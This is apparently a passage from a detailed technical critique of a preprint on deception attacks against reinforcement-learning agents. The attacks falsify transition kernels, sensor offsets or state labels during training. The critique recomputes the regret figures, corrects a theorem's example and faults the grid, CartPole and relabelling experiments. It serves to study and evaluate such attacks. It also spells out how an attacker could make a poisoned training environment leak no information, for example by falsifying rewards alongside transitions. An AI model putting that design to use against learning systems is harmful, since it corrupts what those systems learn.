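The early stop also affects which policy looks best. To find the true best response, suppose first that the agent uses (left, right, stay). If X₁ is true, the agent loses nothing. If X₂ is true, every action takes it to state 1 or keeps it there, where it earns 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 1. The policy's value is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.0 from state 0 and 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 from state 2. Its largest loss is 9.5 − 1.1 = 8.4, and its regret is half of that, 4.20.

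Now suppose that it uses (left, left, stay). Under X₁ its only mistake is to go from state 1 to state 2 by way of state 0, which lowers the value of state 1 from 8.7 to 0.02 + 0.9 × 8.7 = 7.85. Under X₂ it moves back and forth between states 1 and 2, so

$$V(1)=0.15+0.9\,V(2),\qquad V(2)=0.2+0.9\,V(1),$$

which gives 1.74 and 1.76. From state 0 the value is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.74 = 1.66. The largest losses are 0.85 under X₁ and 7.74 under X₂, for a regret of 4.29.

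| Policy in states 0, 1 and 2 | Average value from 0 | From 1 | From 2 | Largest loss under X₁ | Under X₂ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, right, stay | 4.85 | 4.85 | 5.30 | 0 | 8.40 | 4.20 |
| left, left, stay | 5.18 | 4.79 | 5.63 | 0.85 | 7.74 | 4.29 |
| stay, left, right | 4.65 | 4.63 | 5.03 | 8.95 | 0 | 4.48 |

The other 24 policies all have higher regret, and none exceeds the best average value in any column. So if the informed learner must name one action for each state, it does best to act as if X₁ were certainly true, and it loses 4.20, or 44.2% of the best value. The compromise policy does slightly worse by Lu and colleagues' measure of regret. Their overall conclusion still holds, since the learner loses more than two fifths of the reward to an attack that leaks nothing.

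The compromise policy isn't the best from every starting state either, although Lu and colleagues say it is. From state 1 it is worth 4.79, while (left, right, stay) is worth 4.85. Stopping early seems to have hidden this, because after 23 sweeps the values are 4.41 and 4.38, and the compromise appears best from all three states. The early stop lowers the value of (left, right, stay) more because its values converge more slowly under X₂, where the agent stays in one state and each sweep adds only one more reward. When the agent alternates between states 1 and 2, an update of state 2 can use the value of state 1 from the same sweep, so the values converge about twice as fast.

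### The policy-iteration theorem

Lu and colleagues use the example to prove a result about planning. Policy iteration is a standard method for finding the best policy when the kernel is known. It computes the value of the current policy, then finds, in each state, any action that would do better if the agent took it once and followed the current policy afterwards. It switches to those actions and repeats. With a single kernel, it always ends at the best policy.

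Lu and colleagues extend the method to an uncertain kernel by averaging over the possible kernels when comparing actions. Their Theorem 5.1 states that the extended method can fail even when some policy is best from every starting state. They prove this with an example in which the method starts at the policy (left, right, stay) and never leaves it, although (left, left, stay) is better.

The first half of this is correct. In state 1, for example, the exact averages are 4.85 for right, 4.50 for left and 4.43 for stay, so the method keeps "right" as the action. The current action also has the highest average in the other two states. But no policy in this environment is best from every starting state, so the example doesn't meet the theorem's condition. It is a second illustration of their earlier result that such a policy may not exist.

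The theorem is still true, because lowering the example's reward for staying in state 1 from 0.10 to 0.08 repairs the proof. The compromise policy never stays in state 1 under either kernel, so its values don't change. The values of (left, right, stay) fall to 4.76, 4.75 and 5.21, and (left, left, stay) is now the best policy from all three states. Policy iteration still gets stuck, since in state 1 right scores 4.75 and left only 4.41.

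The method misses the better policy because it tests each action by using it once. Going left from state 1 takes the agent to state 2 if X₂ is true, but the current policy then brings it straight back to state 1, where it stays. In the original example, one use of left gains 0.14 under X₂ and loses 0.85 under X₁. An agent that always goes left from state 1 repeats the gain every time it returns there, which happens only if X₂ is true. If X₁ is true, it makes the detour and takes the loss once, then stays in state 2.

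The reweighting of kernels by Su and Petrik, which takes the agent's current state as evidence, corrects this kind of error. They developed it for problems with a fixed number of steps, but the idea carries over. Suppose that the agent starts in a random state and follows (left, right, stay). The discounted number of times it is in state 1 is 1/3 if X₁ is true and 1/3 + 9 = 9.33 if X₂ is true, 28 times as many. With these weights, left scores

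$$\tfrac13\times 7.85+9.33\times 1.14=13.3,$$

while right scores ⅓ × 8.7 + 9.33 × 1.0 = 12.2. The method now switches to left and reaches the compromise policy in a single step.

No fast remedy of this kind is known to work for every problem. Su and Petrik point out that policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by many small adjustments, reach the best policy in an ordinary MDP with a table of states, but can't be expected to do so with several models because that problem is NP-hard. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves similar results for a planner that optimises for the worst kernel instead of the average. Finding the best policy that doesn't randomise is again NP-hard. If the planner may randomise, some problems with only three stages have a policy that is better than all its near neighbours but not the best overall,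 so a search by small steps can end there.

Whether the stuck policy is a failure also depends on the goal. Lu and colleagues introduce their algorithm as a way to minimise regret, measured by the largest loss over starting states. By that measure, the stuck policy, (left, right, stay), is the best of the 27 policies in the original example. In their 2026 slides, on a different problem, they start every episode in a uniformly random state and judge a policy by its average value. By that standard, the compromise is better, at 5.20 against 5.00.

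### How close the theorem comes

If every wrong policy loses more than ε from some starting state, Theorem 3.1 guarantees a regret of at least ε times the probability of guessing the wrong kernel. The least harmful mistake under X₁ is to go right from state 0. The agent still reaches state 2, but through state 1, and the value of state 0 falls from 8.7 to 0.10 + 0.9 × 8.7 = 7.93, a loss of 0.77. The least harmful mistake under X₂ loses the same amount, so ε can be at most 0.77.

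With no leakage, the best guesser is wrong half the time, so the most regret the theorem can guarantee is 0.77 × 0.5 = 0.385, or about 9% of the 4.20 that the informed learner loses. In the two-state environment, the same calculation gave 83%. The two environments offer about the same total reward, and the attack does about the same damage in both. But in the three-state environment the agent can reach its goal by a slightly longer route, and the small loss from that mistake sets ε for all the others.

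The preprint's versions of Fano's inequality give even less. The printed form yields an error probability of 0.23 and a guaranteed regret of about 0.17, while the weakened form yields zero, as it always does with two kernels. Lu and colleagues don't calculate the bound for their example. Doing so would have shown that the theorem accounts for very little of the 44% loss they report. The distortion-rate bound avoids this problem here because at zero leakage it equals the informed learner's regret by definition.

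### Costs, leakage and both learners

Lu and colleagues also give the attacker a budget and use the unequal costs from the earlier section, which are 1.5 for showing X₂ when X₁ is true and 2 for the reverse. In their plots, the regret rises with the budget until it levels off at 44.3%. It reaches this level at a budget of 0.711 when the attacker maximises regret and 0.7285 when the attacker minimises leakage.

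The table gives exact figures for several attacks, for both a trusting learner and an informed one.

| What the attacker shows | Expected cost | Leakage | Trusting learner's regret | Informed learner's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true kernel | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Best channel for a cost of 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.21 bits | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| X₂ whenever it is true, and 93.9% of the time otherwise | 0.704 | 0.03 bits | 4.20 | 4.20 |
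| Always X₂ | 0.75 | 0 | 4.48 | 4.20 |
| Either kernel, by a fair coin | 0.875 | 0 | 4.34 | 4.20 |
| Always X₁ | 1 | 0 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Always the other kernel | 1.75 | 1 bit | 8.68 | 0 |

As in the two-state environment, the swap in the last row hurts only the trusting learner and has the highest attack cost. Among the attacks that leak no information, Lu and colleagues' fair coin has a higher attack cost than always showing X₂ but hurts neither learner more than that does.

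The third row shows why regret stops rising before leakage reaches zero. If the display shows X₁, which happens only 3% of the time, the informed learner knows that X₁ is true and loses nothing. If it shows X₂, the learner gives X₁ a probability of 48.4% and X₂ a probability of 51.6%. Mistaking X₂ for X₁ loses 8.4, and mistaking X₁ for X₂ loses 8.95. Weighted by their probabilities, the two losses are equal. The remaining 0.03 bits of leakage therefore don't help the learner decide, and its regret is the same as if it had seen no display.

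No attack with a budget below 0.704 can raise the informed learner's regret to 4.20. Below that budget, the most harmful attack uses only the lie that takes up less of the budget, which adds 5.97 to the regret per unit of budget, compared with 4.2 for the other lie. An attacker that minimises leakage instead uses both lies and needs a budget of about 0.723 to reach 4.20, at which point it leaks less than a hundredth of a bit. The preprint's figures for these two budgets, 0.711 and 0.7285, are both slightly higher than the exact values. Lu and colleagues tried a sequence of separate budgets, and the spacing between them may explain some of the difference.

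### A grid world with a slippery floor

The first of the three learning tasks uses a twelve-cell grid, including one wall cell, from a textbook by Russell and Norvig. Lu and colleagues took the settings from *Q learning block world*, code written as homework for a machine learning class. The agent receives +1 for reaching the green cell and −1 for reaching the red one, and either ends the episode. Each move subtracts 0.04 from its total reward. The agent learns by tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each cell and updates it after every move.

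The two kernels differ in how reliably the agent moves in the direction it intends. In Lu and colleagues' example, α is the probability that it does so, although they call it a slip probability. With α = 0.8, an agent that tries to go east succeeds 80% of the time, goes north 10% of the time and goes south 10% of the time. With α = 0.2, it succeeds 20% of the time and goes north 40% and south 40%, so it is more likely to go east if it aims north or south. Both settings are equally likely, and the attacker flips a fair coin to choose which one the agent trains under.

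Lu and colleagues plot the regret under the random attack for each starting cell and compare it with the regret under a deterministic attack, "which the agent can reverse". They find that the random attack causes more regret. The text accompanying the plot gives no regret values, number of training runs or measure of variation.

A more serious problem is that the comparison uses two different kinds of victim. Under the random attack, the agent is a trusting learner, which uses whatever policy it learned in the false environment. Under the deterministic attack, it must have reversed the deception. With only two kernels, the only reversible deterministic deception is the swap, and a trusting learner always loses twice as much to a swap as to a fair coin. If both victims had been trusting, the deterministic attack would have caused more loss from every starting cell, apart from errors in learning.

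In the three-state example, this amounts to comparing a trusting learner's loss of 4.34 to the coin with an informed learner's loss of zero to the swap. A fair comparison uses the same kind of learner for both. A trusting learner loses 4.34 to the coin and 8.68 to the swap, while an informed learner loses 4.20 to the coin and nothing to the swap. The preprint's theory is about informed learners, but the grid experiment doesn't test them. An informed learner would have to plan one policy for both floors, and its regret might be well below that of the victims in the plot.

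The two floors are also easy to tell apart after deployment. A move in an open part of the grid gives 1.2 bits of evidence on average about which floor the agent is on, so an agent that could still adapt would reach odds of 100 to 1 in about six moves.

### Shifted readings in CartPole

In the second task, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. At each step it sees the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It learns by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The attacker adds an offset to these readings, either zero or (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3) with equal probability, and keeps it the same throughout training. Each offset corresponds to a different kernel with its own best policy.

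The plot shows regret over about 100 episodes for four cases. In three, the attack is random, and the victim uses the policy it learned under the first offset, the one it learned under the second, or a random choice between the two. Again, the victim learned these policies from false readings. The fourth case is a deterministic attack, which the text doesn't describe.

The plot's vertical axis runs to 25,000. According to the simulator's documentation, Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, an agent earns 1 for every step and an episode lasts at most 500 steps. Regret in one episode therefore can't exceed 500, so the plot must show running totals, which could reach at most 50,000 after 100 episodes. Lu and colleagues don't give final figures or say how many times they repeated the training, though results from deep Q-learning can vary a lot between runs.

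An offset of 0.3 is also large enough that anyone who knows the simulator would notice it before the first move. All four true values start between −0.05 and 0.05, and an episode ends when the pole leans more than 0.2095 radians, or 12 degrees. With the offset, the first reading of the angle is between −0.35 and −0.25, which is already beyond that limit.

In the model of Lu and colleagues, noticing the offset in training doesn't help by itself, because the real environment may have an offset too, and the one seen in training carries no information about it. But the starting readings for the two possible offsets don't overlap, so the first reading after deployment is enough to identify the real one. The physics of the pole is the same in both cases, so an agent that knew the two possible offsets could learn a policy under either one, then subtract any difference after that first reading and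 lose nothing. This is easier than in the two-state environment, where the agent has to make a move to find out which kernel is real.

The zero leakage also depends on how the attacker applies its false offset. Lu and colleagues write the false offset as a replacement for the true one, but they also describe the attacker as adding its perturbation to the agent's readings. If the attacker added its offset to the true one, the total would be zero, one or two times the offset, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. The agent could infer the true offset from a total of zero or a double offset, but not from a single one, so it would learn half a bit on average.

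### Relabelled states and honest rewards

The third task is the state-relabelling attack on three states, where the six equally likely kernels are relabellings of one another. In the first kernel, "right" usually moves the agent from state 0 towards state 2, "left" usually moves it back, and "stay" mostly keeps it in place. In each training episode, the environment draws a true kernel, the attacker applies a random relabelling, and the agent records 100 transitions. The agent then estimates the kernel from how often each transition occurred. Lu and colleagues plot the increase in regret over 20 episodes, again without giving the values in the text.

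Theorem 3.1 doesn't strictly apply to this test, because it requires each kernel to have a different best policy, and two of the six kernels share one. In both, state 2, which has the highest rewards, is at the right end, while states 0 and 1 swap places. Going right also gives the highest immediate reward in every state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy under both kernels is to go right everywhere, so a learner that confuses them loses no reward.

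The attack also leaves the rewards unchanged, although they depend on the true state. In state 0, left earns 1.0, stay 1.1 and right 1.3, and each reward rises by 1 with each successive state.

Suppose the agent's display shows state 0, and the agent chooses stay and receives 3.1. If it knows the reward table, it can infer that it is really in state 2. Once it has received rewards in two different states, it can work out the third label by elimination, then correct all its records and estimate the true kernel from them.

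Let Z stand for the rewards. The information in everything that the agent sees is

$$I(X;Y,Z)=I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y).$$

The first term is zero, as Lu and colleagues intend, because the relabelled transitions alone are equally likely under all six kernels. The second is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, which is all the information there is about the kernel. An informed learner can infer the relabelling from the rewards, then the kernel from the relabelling and the transitions, so neither the rewards nor the transitions need to identify the kernel alone. The learner's regret would therefore be zero, apart from errors from having only 100 transitions.

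Lu and colleagues don't say whether the agent knows the reward table. They say only that it doesn't know the true kernel and does know that the six candidates are equally likely. But their theory treats the kernel as the only unknown, which suggests that the agent knows the table. The best policy π*(X) depends on X alone, which makes sense only if the rewards are fixed and known, and an informed learner couldn't plan without knowing them. A learner that didn't know the table couldn't match rewards to true states. It would learn a policy that suits the false labels, and that policy would fail when the labels changed back.

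Random noise in the rewards would slow the informed learner but not stop it. If 100 transitions were spread evenly over the three states, the learner would see about 33 rewards from each. If each reward varied with a standard deviation of 1, the average for a state would have a standard error of about 0.17. The states' mean rewards differ by one point, so 100 transitions would usually be enough to identify the labels.

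To close this gap, the attacker must also change the rewards, so that the agent receives the reward the displayed state would have given. The records then fit the false kernel in every respect, and no information leaks. But the attacker needs control over a second signal, and if changes to that signal count against the attack budget, the budget must cover them too.

The same precaution applies to the three-state planning example, where every action in every state leads to a different state under X₁ than under X₂, and the three rewards available from any one state are all different. If an attacker falsified only the transitions in the agent's records while the rewards came from the real moves, a single reward would identify the true kernel. An attacker that replaces the whole simulator, as in the grid attack, avoids this problem because the simulator then gives rewards for the moves it shows.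 The problem doesn't occur in CartPole, since every step earns the same reward.
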